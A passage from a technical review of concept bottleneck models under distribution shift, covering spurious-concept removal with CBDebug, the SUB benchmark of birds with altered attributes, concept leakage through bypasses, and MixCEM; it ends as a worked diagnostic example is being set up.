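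The linear CBM's reported accuracies after deletion, 0% on both mismatched groups and 100% on both matched groups, seem more likely to be a mistake than a real result. To get them, the model would have to detect the background perfectly and ignore the bird, and the full model came nowhere near that. Bénard and colleagues attribute them to the model having no useful signal left, but a model without any signal would give every image the same label, so it would score 100% on both groups of one class and 0% on both groups of the other.

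Retraining on the bird concepts improved both mismatched groups for both models, by 6 to 13 points, but the retrained Hoeffding CBM still recognised 82.7% of waterbirds on water and only 41.3% of those on land. If similar birds appear on both backgrounds, this gap means that the scores for "duck-like body" and the other bird concepts depend on the background as well as the bird. CLIP computes these scores from the whole image, so water around a bird may raise the score for "duck-like body". Deleting concepts from the label predictor cannot repair this part of the problem, because it is an encoder failure.

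Bénard and colleagues saw another collapse on a five-class version of MetaShift. Most training images of beds included cats, while the test images included dogs. The linear CBM recognised 78% of the test beds, but none after the concept "cat" was deleted. The Hoeffding CBM fell only from 87% to 82%. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut. But the test beds had dogs on them, so a score that responded only to cats should have helped little even before the deletion. The "cat" score probably also responds to dogs or to bedrooms. Over six shifts of this kind, the linear CBM lost an average of 6.9 points after deletion, and the Hoeffding CBM lost 1.7.

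### CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra give two general reasons why deletion alone can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted ones, as the bird concepts above appear to do. The model may also have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it never learned to use better ones. Their method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data after a user has marked the spurious concepts. It has three steps before the final retraining:

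1. **Label.** The encoder scores every training image on the marked concepts, such as "lake" and "forest". These scores, written v, stand in for background labels, which nobody has to supply.
2. **Reweight.** Each training image receives a weight, so that the marked concepts no longer predict the class as well as before.
3. **Augment.** Images with low weights, which mostly show the usual pairing of bird and background, are likely to receive an added piece of a marked concept. For a post-hoc CBM, CBDebug blends 75% of the original image with 25% of a generated picture, for example of bamboo. The class label stays the same.

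To find the weights, CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random. Shuffling breaks any link between the class y and the scores v. A classifier then learns to tell the shuffled pairs from the real ones. If it gives a pair the probability η of being shuffled, the weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

With an ideal classifier and two datasets of equal size, this equals p(v)p(y) / p(v, y), which is the frequency the pair would have if background and class were independent, divided by its actual frequency. A waterbird on land is rare in the real data, so it receives a high weight. The next table shows the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user, alongside the weights that the formula would give if v were the true background.

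| Group | Training images | Average weight in CBDebug | Weight from the true background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

CBDebug's weights reduce the correlation between bird type and background but don't eliminate it. Before reweighting, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, compared with 5% of the landbirds. After reweighting, the weighted shares are about 60% and 12%. If bird type and background were independent, both shares would be 26%.

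Finally, CBDebug retrains only the label predictor of the post-hoc CBM on the new data. Enouen and Galhotra also tested PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches instead of words, and retrained the whole model. Six computer science graduate students marked the spurious concepts. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The MetaShift task is different again, with cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

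| Method | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Deletion only | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 55.6% | 87.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 25.9% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 55.6% |
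| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases, by 5 to 26 points. Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but hurt the post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the post-hoc CBM uses only 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 and so has more left after a deletion.

The largest gain, the post-hoc CBM's 51.9% on Waterbirds, is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. Reweighting alone did slightly better there, so augmentation seems to have contributed nothing. The students also disagreed about which of the post-hoc CBM's concepts to delete for Waterbirds. Their average agreement was 51%, compared with 98% on PIP-Net's image patches.

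Feedback from a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave better results than the students' feedback on Waterbirds and slightly worse ones on MetaShift. With this feedback, CBDebug raised the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

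The top concepts after retraining show why the weights matter. When Enouen and Galhotra deleted the marked concepts and retrained the post-hoc CBM on the unchanged data, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its top concepts. The students had seen only the concepts the model was using, so other background concepts remained in the list of 533. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for each class, such as "duck-like body" and "olive crown", all described the bird.

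Another advantage of reweighting over deletion is that it makes the background less useful during training whatever the concepts are called, whereas deletion removes the background only where a concept's name mentions it. For example, if the score for "duck-like body" rises when there is water in the picture, reweighting makes that rise less useful for predicting the class, so the label predictor is less likely to give the concept a large weight. The score still changes with the background because the post-hoc CBM's encoder stays frozen.

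## Concept changes that the scores do not register

On Waterbirds, the CBMs failed even though their scores registered the new backgrounds. In the last of the four cases distinguished earlier, by contrast, a true concept changes but its score does not. One cause is an encoder that infers concepts from the kind of object in the image. Blue jays have blue crowns, so an encoder that recognises a blue jay by its body can score "blue crown" correctly on every ordinary photograph without using the crown.

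*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested CBMs on 38,400 synthetic images of birds, each with one attribute that its species does not normally have. Given an image of a blue jay with a yellow crown, a CBM still predicted a blue crown. Its other concept predictions also exactly matched the blue jays in its training data.

### Generating and checking the images

An image generator starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. When Bader and colleagues asked the generator FLUX.1-dev for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated two images in parallel from the same noise, one with a prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other with a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown, which is easier to draw.

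At each step, the generator predicts the noise in both images. Where the two predictions are similar, the method replaces them with their average, and elsewhere it leaves them unchanged. The share of the image that it averages is

η = ((t − 0.2) / (t_max − 0.2))¹⁰

where t falls from 1 to 0 during generation, and t_max is 0.9 for colours and shapes and 0.6 for patterns. Above t_max the method averages everything, and below 0.2 nothing. The first image can thus take over the yellow crown early on and still develop into a blue jay. The second image is then discarded. For shapes and patterns, the second text names a species with the desired attribute, such as a hummingbird for a needle-shaped beak.

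Bader and colleagues kept the 33 of 200 CUB species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 trial images, and 45 attributes that a visual question-answering model could identify reliably. They generated 500 images for each of the 1,485 combinations of species and attribute. They then used the question-answering model to discard images without the new attribute, and kept the 50 images per combination for which its confidence was highest. After human checks, 768 combinations with 32 attributes remained.

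Four volunteers checked 40 images per attribute and judged the labels correct 98.9% of the time for the 17 attributes that also belong to the standard CBM vocabulary. This figure is slightly inflated because Bader and colleagues had used the same answers to remove weak attributes. In a second test, people picked the intended attribute from a list for 94.0% of the images. The volunteers also judged whether each bird still looked like its species, and for 27 of the 33 species, most images did. SUB scores only the concepts, so an image of a blue jay with a yellow crown does not need a correct species label.

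### How often CBMs detect the new attribute

The table shows how often each model detects the new attribute and how often it correctly stops detecting the replaced one. The last column gives each model's accuracy on all 112 concepts in ordinary CUB photographs. "Confidence" means the training labels were the annotators' degrees of certainty instead of yes or no. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score.

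| Model | Training labels | Detects new attribute | Drops old attribute | CUB concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Species, yes/no | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM | Species, yes/no | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| One network per concept | Species, yes/no | 0.39% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | Species, yes/no | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Independent CBM | Species, confidence | 12.9% | 94.0% | 85.5% |
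| Joint CBM | Species, confidence | 5.8% | 94.0% | 86.1% |
| Independent CBM | Photograph, yes/no | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM | Photograph, yes/no | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| Independent CBM | Photograph, confidence | 11.2% | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Joint CBM | Photograph, confidence | 6.1% | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Humans | none | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

A model that predicted "absent" for every attribute would detect no new attributes but drop every old one. The CBM with a separate network for each concept came very close to this. It still scored 79.4% on CUB, because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any one bird.

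One therefore has to read the two measures together. The independent CBM trained on yes-or-no species labels reported the old attribute, which was no longer there, on 48.4% of the images and the new one on only 40.8%. The CEM reported the new attribute on 45.7% and the old one on only 12.8%. Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. But random guessing would also report the old attribute half the time, far more often than the CEM did.

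The drop from 96.7% to 40.8% also compares two different measures, since accuracy on CUB counts correct "absent" answers and detection on SUB does not. On the attributes that SUB tests, the independent CBM's accuracy on CUB was 95.9%. If a fifth of those labels were "present" and every error were a missed attribute, the model would still have detected about 80% of the attributes present. The fall in detection is therefore large even on this cautious estimate.

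Humans scored lower than this CBM on CUB because the species labels often differ from what a photograph shows, but they did far better on SUB.

### Vision-language models

Many CBMs take their concept scores from CLIP, so Bader and colleagues also tested two versions of CLIP and four similar models. Each model had to choose either "none" or one attribute from a group, such as the crown colours. Random guessing would pick the new attribute only 9.3% of the time, so the results are not directly comparable with those of the CBMs.

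The six models picked the new attribute on 39.2% to 46.8% of the images, compared with 92.4% for humans. They picked the old attribute on 18.3% to 26.9%, two to three times the rate of random guessing. A CBM that uses CLIP's scores can therefore inherit the tendency to report what a species usually looks like.

### Labels copied from the species

Koh and colleagues assign concept labels by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues point out that an encoder could then recognise the species, look up its labels and reach 100% concept accuracy without using the individual attributes. An encoder can even be penalised under these labels for detecting a visible attribute. In about 64% of the cases where the species label and a photograph's annotation disagree, the annotator saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent.

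Saralajew and colleagues trained an encoder that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image, so they could see which patch determined the score. With species labels, the patch was near the correct body part for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. The encoder often used the head to predict concepts about other parts, because the head is especially useful for identifying the species. With labels for individual photographs, the patch was near the correct part for 59% of the head concepts and 46% of the body concepts.

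Labels for individual photographs did not solve the problem on SUB, which suggests that species labels are not the only cause. With photograph-level labels, the independent CBM was less likely to predict the old attribute (26.4% instead of 48.4%), but also less likely to predict the new one (32.8% instead of 40.8%). Part of the change may be a greater tendency to predict "absent".

*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by checking whether the new attribute scores higher than the usual one. For a network that scores all attributes from the whole image, it did so on 44.4% of the SUB images after training on species labels and on 52.3% after training on labels for individual photographs. Even with the better labels, the usual attribute scored higher on almost half of the images.

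### Attributes that occur together

An encoder can also infer one attribute from another. In CUB, birds with a blue forehead usually have a blue crown as well, so each is evidence for the other. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and a CBM's encoder still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still predicted two of the three after they removed the whole head.

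To study the effect, Heidemann and colleagues generated scenes with simple 3D shapes and treated each shape as a concept. In one training set, cubes and rings always appeared together. The encoder learned to recognise rings, but its accuracy for cubes was only 44% on test images where the shapes appeared independently. Its accuracy for cylinders, which it normally recognised almost perfectly, fell to 77%, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share visual features. In a similar experiment with another pair of shapes, a test set with the same correlation as the training data did not reveal the problem.

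Training one network per shape raised the accuracy for cylinders by 21 points but left cubes at 44%. Separate networks prevent one badly learned concept from harming the others, but each can still learn to detect the wrong shape. Giving more weight to training images that contain only one of two correlated shapes worked better. When cubes and cones had a correlation of 0.94, this raised the accuracy for cubes from 75.6% to 83.2%. Reweighting cannot help if the two concepts never occur separately.

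Another remedy is to restrict which part of the image the encoder can use for each concept. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) assigns each concept to a body part, so that the score for throat colour cannot come from the wing. With part positions marked on about 27 training images, the model reached roughly three-quarters of the localisation accuracy it achieved with all the images marked. Species accuracy hardly changed, so it could not be used to check whether the concept scores came from the correct parts.

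### Are the synthetic images to blame?

Generated images may differ from photographs in texture, lighting or sharpness. SUB therefore combines a changed attribute with a possible low-level shift, and an encoder might miss a yellow crown because it performs poorly on generated images. The bird classifier's perfect results on the trial images do not rule this out, because Bader and colleagues chose the species based on those results, and a classifier can recognise a species without recognising each attribute.

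The necessary control is a set of images made with the same generator and method, in which every bird has its usual attributes. If a CBM detected nearly all the blue crowns on generated blue jays but missed the yellow ones, the generator's style could not be the main cause. If it missed both, a low-level shift would be the more likely explanation. Bader and colleagues report no CBM scores for such images. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents synthetic benchmarks for this kind of comparison, in which researchers can separately vary properties such as the choice of concepts and the quality of the annotations.

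Ngo and colleagues provide a partial control with real photographs of the same species. For the network that uses the whole image, SUB's substitute attribute scored higher than the usual one on 15.8% of the photographs and 44.4% of the SUB images. The changed attribute may have caused this increase, but so might the generator's style, because more random scores would also move the share towards 50%.

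For attributes outside the head, separate networks that each receive a crop of one body region scored the new attribute above the one it replaced on 71.9% of the SUB images, compared with 52.5% for the network that uses the whole image. Random scores could not explain the 71.9% result, so the generated images contain usable evidence of many new attributes.

Two further experiments by Ngo and colleagues do not use the generator. The same program draws both the training and test images in FunnyBirds, a set of imaginary birds. Ngo and colleagues held out ten of the 50 species, and all the parts of these ten appeared in training but in other combinations. A joint CBM recognised 94% to 99% of the parts on familiar species, but only 26% of the tails, 72% of the beaks, 77% of the eyes and 81% of the wings on the new ones. Networks that each received a crop of one part stayed at 98% or higher.

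The second experiment used photographs of real traffic signs with new combinations of frame and pictogram. In 84% of the cases where a joint CBM predicted the wrong pictogram, that pictogram had appeared with the same frame in training. Based on pictogram frequencies alone, the expected share would be 18%.

New species and new signs are new classes, so neither experiment is strictly a concept-level shift. Both still show that encoders can fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts without any change in how the images were produced. It is unclear how much of the failure on SUB is due to the synthetic images.

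### Unchanged scores as a symptom of failure

Suppose an encoder gives every bird it recognises as a blue jay a score of 0.9 for "blue crown" and 0.1 for "yellow crown". If every blue jay in the target domain had a yellow crown, both scores would be wrong for every blue jay, but the distribution of scores would stay the same, both overall and among blue jays. Even a comparison within each class would therefore miss the failure. Choi and colleagues' repair for encoder failures relies on that comparison, so it would leave the encoder unchanged.

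To distinguish a robust encoder from an unresponsive one, a researcher needs to know whether the true concepts have changed. In SUB, the text given to the generator specifies the change. For ordinary target data, someone has to annotate a sample of images, preferably including some with attributes unusual for their class.

An easier test is to hide the relevant part of an image and see whether the concept's score falls. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes, a CEM's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell about half as much when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

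## Missing concepts and bypasses around the bottleneck

Saralajew and colleagues' blurring test suggests that a CEM's label predictor uses information that the concept scores do not express. CEMs and several similar models deliberately pass such information to the predictor, because a list of named concepts often omits something the task requires. The extra information makes up for missing concepts, but a distribution shift can change it too.

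### Three definitions of a complete concept set

Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score that is 1 if predictions from the concept scores alone can be as accurate as the original network's, and 0 if they can be no more accurate than random guessing.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, use information instead. With X for the images, C for the true concepts and Y for the labels, they call the data concept-complete if

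I(X; Y) ≤ I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. The concepts must reveal at least as much about the label as the image does. This condition doesn't mention a label predictor, so a concept set can meet it even if a linear predictor could not use the information.

Choi and colleagues compare the two domains. They call a concept set complete if some label predictor g of the permitted type gives

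P_pred(D_s) = P_pred(D_t)

A predictor that always gives the same answer satisfies this condition. If W is zero and the bias b is 1 for waterbird and 0 for landbird, every image in both domains gets the logits 1 and 0. Every concept set is therefore complete, including an empty one, and the failure that Choi and colleagues call an incomplete concept set can never occur. They add that their definition implies a mapping from concept scores to labels that covers both domains, so they presumably had an accurate predictor in mind. An explicit requirement would be that, for some small ε, a single g satisfies

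accuracy of g in D_s ≥ 1 − ε and accuracy of g in D_t ≥ 1 − ε

If each class has the same frequency in both domains, the original condition then follows approximately, because the share of images that g assigns to a class can differ between the domains by at most 2ε. For tasks where even the full image is not enough for near-perfect accuracy, the threshold could be the accuracy of the best classifier on the backbone's features.

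The definitions give different answers for the earlier model that scores only "water background" and is applied to a target domain where the backgrounds are reversed. The last column of the table pools equal numbers of images from both domains.

| Measure | Source only | Target only | Both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information about the label, concept / image | 1 bit / 1 bit | 1 bit / 1 bit | 0 bits / 1 bit |
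| Some predictor has equal P_pred | – | – | Yes |
| Some predictor is accurate in both | – | – | No |

The completeness score and the mutual information reveal the missing bird concepts only on the pooled data, which requires labels from the target domain.

Choi and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment shows the same problem with real images. Their concept bank contained nothing about birds, yet the post-hoc CBM was slightly more accurate than the linear probe in the source domain. If the probe stands in for the original network, the completeness score is slightly above 1, so the bank's incompleteness became apparent only when the backgrounds were reversed.

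Choi and colleagues' adaptation method later added five concept vectors learned from the unlabelled target images. An automatic annotation procedure named three of them feathers, wings and beak. This suggests that the backbone's features already contained the missing information, although the automatic names are only guesses at what the vectors represent.

Whether a concept set is complete also depends on which concept labels are treated as true. CUB's species-level labels give each of the 200 species its own combination of the 112 attributes, so the attributes determine the species and the set is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say they use these labels for this reason. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. They trained classifiers on the original annotations of individual photographs, without the images, and the best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time.

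### Letting extra information through

The usual remedy for an incomplete vocabulary is to give the label predictor access to more than the named concepts. There are several ways to do this:

- A residual post-hoc CBM adds a term r that it computes directly from the features, so that logits = Wv + b + r(φ(x)).
- A hybrid CBM adds unnamed scores to the named ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 50 or 200 of them.
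- A CEM computes two lists of numbers, called embeddings, for each concept. One represents the concept as present and the other as absent. The model blends them according to the probability that the concept is present and passes the result to the label predictor. Because the embeddings depend on the image, they can carry details that the concept's name does not cover.

To measure the benefit, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only 22 of the 112 concepts in CUB, including bill shape and breast colour, and 9 of the 85 in AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

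| Model | Bypass | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | – | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain CBM | No | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM | No | 69.0% | 48.9% | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Residual post-hoc CBM | Yes | 71.8% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Hybrid CBM | Yes | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
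| CEM | Yes | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

Models without a bypass lost between 11 and 20 points when the concepts were removed, while those with one lost at most about 2. The nine concepts left for AwA2, such as "stripes" and "flippers", cannot reliably distinguish 50 animals, so the last three models must get much of their label information from outside the named concepts, which is leakage by design.

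### Leakage poisoning

A bypass becomes a problem when the input changes and a user tries to correct the model. Suppose a model computes the waterbird logit as 2 × webbed feet + 1 × water background + r, where r comes from the bypass. On a clean photograph of the duck on the pond, the concept scores are 0.8 and 0.6 and r is 0.3, so the logit is 2.5. Noise lowers both concept scores and reduces r to −3. A user who can still see the duck restores both scores, but r is still −3, so the logit is −0.8 and the model predicts "landbird". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

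They tested it with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen colour values in an image to their maximum or to zero. The noise changed at most 10% of the values, so an annotator could still recognise the bird's attributes, which makes this a low-level shift. A simulated user corrected groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, in random order. The table shows accuracy on CUB with all 112 concepts.

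| Model | No corrections, clean | No corrections, noisy | All corrected, clean | All corrected, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Residual post-hoc CBM | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

The noise badly damaged all three models' predictions. A plain CBM recovers completely once the user has corrected every concept, because each correction replaces the concept's score with 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The label predictor then receives the same numbers for the clean and the noisy image, so it gives the same answer.

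The two post-hoc models allow the most direct comparison because they differ mainly in the residual term. With all concepts corrected, the residual added about 5 points on clean images and subtracted more than 33 on noisy ones. The loss is much larger than the variation between training runs, while the gain is smaller than that variation.

A CEM has the same weakness. When a user marks a concept as present, the model uses that concept's "present" embedding, but it still computes the embedding from the noisy image. On CIFAR-10, a CEM with every concept corrected was right on about 91% of clean images and 75% of noisy ones, while a plain CBM reached 89% on both. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the CEM's embeddings for CUB in two dimensions, the clean and noisy images still formed separate groups after the corrections.

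The plain CBM's 98% overstates what a real user could achieve. The simulated user supplied species labels, which identify the species even when some attributes are hidden in the photograph. Someone who corrected only what they could see would supply less information.

### A minimum standard for interventions

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a property called bounded intervenability. Let S be any subset of the concepts and c_S their true values. On any test distribution, a model whose concepts in S have been corrected should satisfy

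E_test[probability the model gives the true label] ≥ E_data[P(y | c_S)]

The right-hand side describes an ideal classifier that uses the corrected concepts and the usual relation between concepts and labels, but not the image. A model that also receives the image should do at least as well. To estimate this bound, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a small neural network on true concepts, hiding each one with 25% probability so that the network could handle any subset.

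This standard suits low-level shifts, but less so shifts that change the relation between a concept and the label. Suppose a user corrects only "water background" in the reversed Waterbirds. The background determines the label in the source domain, so the bound is 100%. In the target domain, a classifier that used only the corrected background would score 0%. To reach the bound, a model would have to ignore the background and recognise every bird. A model that fell short would therefore not necessarily be handling corrections badly.

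The standard also conflicts with the purpose of a bypass. A bypass compensates for missing concepts only if information from the image still reaches the label predictor after a correction, but the model must keep damaged information out of the predictor to remain correctable under noise.

### MixCEM

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own model, MixCEM, tries to open the bypass only when its information is reliable. Like a CEM, it has a "present" and an "absent" embedding for each concept, but it splits each into a global part, which is the same for every image, and a residual part, which it computes from the image. For the "present" embedding of concept i,

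c_i⁺ = global_i⁺ + (1 − H(p_i)) × residual_i⁺(x)

and the "absent" embedding has the same form. Here p_i is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the model predicts a 99% probability that a crown is blue, the entropy H is about 0.08 and 92% of the residual gets through. At 90%, H is 0.47 and 53% gets through. At 50%, H is 1 and only the global part remains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose entropy because a CEM's concept predictions on CUB were much less certain for noisy images than for clean ones.

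Three further steps help the gate work. An extra training term rewards MixCEM for predicting the label from the global parts and the true concepts alone. Training also drops residuals at random so that the model learns to predict without them, and at test time the model averages 50 predictions with different residuals dropped. Platt scaling, fitted on validation data, then adjusts the concept probabilities to better reflect how often the model is right.

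On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM. It scored 74.5% on CUB with 22 concepts and 88.7% on AwA2 with 9. Its concept predictions were slightly worse than the best model's on four of six tasks.

MixCEM's main advantage appeared when the simulated user corrected its concept predictions on noisy images. On AwA2 with 9 concepts, it was up to about 48 points more accurate than a CEM, and up to 41 points more accurate than IntCEM, a CEM with additional training for interventions. Among the models designed to cope with missing concepts, only MixCEM usually met the bound. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to unreliable concept labels.

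Without user corrections, the gain was smaller. On CUB with 22 concepts and 5% noise, MixCEM reached 29.7% and a CEM 24.1%, compared with nearly 74% for both on clean images. At noise levels above 10%, MixCEM was no better than the other models until a user made corrections.

The advantage under correction extended to blurred, rotated and low-resolution images. In another test, the models learned to add handwritten digits and then had to add digits from photographs of house numbers. With all available concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's and about 7 points higher than IntCEM's. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

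On TravelingBirds, where each species appears on a different kind of background at test time, MixCEM's ranking depended on the concept set. With 22 concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate model both with and without corrections. With every concept corrected, it beat IntCEM by more than 10 points on the new backgrounds. With all 112 concepts and no corrections, MixCEM was less accurate on the new backgrounds than the plain CBM, the hybrid CBM and ProbCBM, which uses learned average embeddings for corrected concepts.

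Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that models with constant concept representations are less able to exploit a misleading background. This could explain the results for the plain CBM and ProbCBM, but the hybrid CBM has 50 unnamed scores that could carry information about the background, so something else must have contributed.

They list several limitations:

- MixCEM has more parameters and more training settings than a CEM.
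- If a shift makes a concept unrecognisable even to an expert, nobody can correct it, and some poisoned information may still get through.
- With missing concepts, corrections do not always restore the accuracy on clean images. On AwA2 with 9 concepts, correcting all of them gave about 98% on clean images and 84% on noisy ones.

Another potential weakness is that the gate closes only when the concept predictions become uncertain. It would stay open if an encoder confidently reported attributes a bird does not have, as Heidemann and colleagues' encoder did in the earlier example of a removed bill. MixCEM may therefore protect better against noise than against unfamiliar combinations of attributes.

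### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Bypasses make it hard to tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from its named concepts. Saralajew and colleagues measured this by training a new linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. They trained a second probe on the scores rounded to yes or no. If a model is much more accurate than the first probe, its label predictor probably uses information other than the concept scores.

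| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on yes/no scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Plain CBM | Photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Plain CBM | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

With labels for individual photographs, the CEM was 15 points more accurate than a probe trained on its concept scores. A probe trained on its embeddings reached 68.6%, which shows that the embeddings contained information missing from the scores. The plain CBM has no bypass, so its gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points probably reflect differences between training the model and training the probe. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass, and the CEM's 15-point gap is stronger evidence.

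Leakage can also occur inside the scores. With photograph labels, rounding the CEM's scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by another 13 points, to 38.8%, so their exact sizes carried information about the species. The remaining accuracy is close to the 37.5% that the annotators' own answers support. The plain CBM's rounded scores supported a much higher 52.1%, even though its label predictor receives only the scores.

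To find out how this information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues limited which part of the image the encoder could use for each score. All the models in the next table had species labels and learned only to predict concepts. The last column again shows the accuracy of a probe on the scores.

| Area available for each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
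| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the encoder to patches of 33 × 33 pixels lowered concept accuracy by about 5 points but species accuracy by 29 points. Much of the species information in ordinary concept scores therefore seems to come from outside the small area that best shows the attribute. Training the patch-based model on species as well made its concept scores more useful for predicting species, raising species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but the scores matched the named concepts less well, with concept accuracy falling from 90% to 71%.

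The comparison is not exact, because changing the area also meant changing the backbone, and very small patches cannot show a whole wing pattern. A model that uses only the concepts could also exceed 37.5%, because each photograph had only one annotator and a yes-or-no answer omits visible detail such as the shade of a colour. Saralajew and colleagues do not consider all leakage harmful, since an incomplete vocabulary may require some. They argue that researchers should find out where extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

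### Testing a model with a bypass

Choi and colleagues' definition of a low-level shift assumes that if the distribution of concept scores stays the same, so does the distribution of predictions. This is no longer true for a model with a bypass. Suppose the bypass is linear, r = Uφ(x). A corruption that changes the features by Δ then changes the logits by

WCΔ + UΔ

If Δ is perpendicular to every concept vector, the scores stay the same, but the logits still change by UΔ. Comparing only the scores would make the encoder look robust and would not reveal why the predictions are wrong.

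A concept-level shift can also do harm through the bypass. Suppose a user notices that a model relies on the background and sets the weight of "water background" to zero. The label predictor no longer uses the encoder's score for that concept, which is still correct, but U may also respond to water. A linear residual has the same form as a linear probe, which also failed on the reversed Waterbirds. Reweighting the training images would help only if the retraining included the bypass.

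With paired images, such as the same bird before and after adding noise or on a pond and on a lawn, one can test the bypass separately by setting every concept to the same values for both images and comparing the logits. A plain CBM must give identical logits, so any difference comes from the bypass. Without pairs, one can train a probe on the concept scores in the source domain and apply it to labelled target images. If the probe stays accurate while the model's accuracy falls, the bypass is the likely cause.

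## Finding which part of a predictor has failed

A drop in accuracy in the target domain could come from the encoder, the label predictor or the concept vocabulary. A researcher with class labels and concept annotations for some target images can find out which by replacing one part at a time and measuring accuracy again. Without these labels and annotations, most of the evidence comes from automatic repairs. If changing only one part restores accuracy, that part may have been the cause.

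### A worked example

Suppose a model has two concept scores, a for "aquatic bird" and b for "water background". On clean images, each score is correctly +1 if its concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The model predicts "waterbird" if a + 2b is above 0. The two classes are equally common. In the source domain, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so a + 2b is always 3 or −3 and the model makes no mistakes.

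In one target domain, the backgrounds are swapped, so none of them match the birds. In another, the backgrounds still match the birds, but a corruption turns every score s into 0.3s − 0.5, so +1 becomes −0.2 and −1 becomes −0.8.

| Target image | a | b | a + 2b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, swapped background | 1 | −1 | −1 | Landbird |
| Landbird, swapped background | −1 | 1 | 1 | Waterbird |
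| Waterbird, corrupted | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | Landbird |
| Landbird, corrupted | −0.8 | −0.8 | −2.4 | Landbird |

Accuracy falls to 0% with swapped backgrounds and to 50% with the corruption. Three tests help to find the cause:

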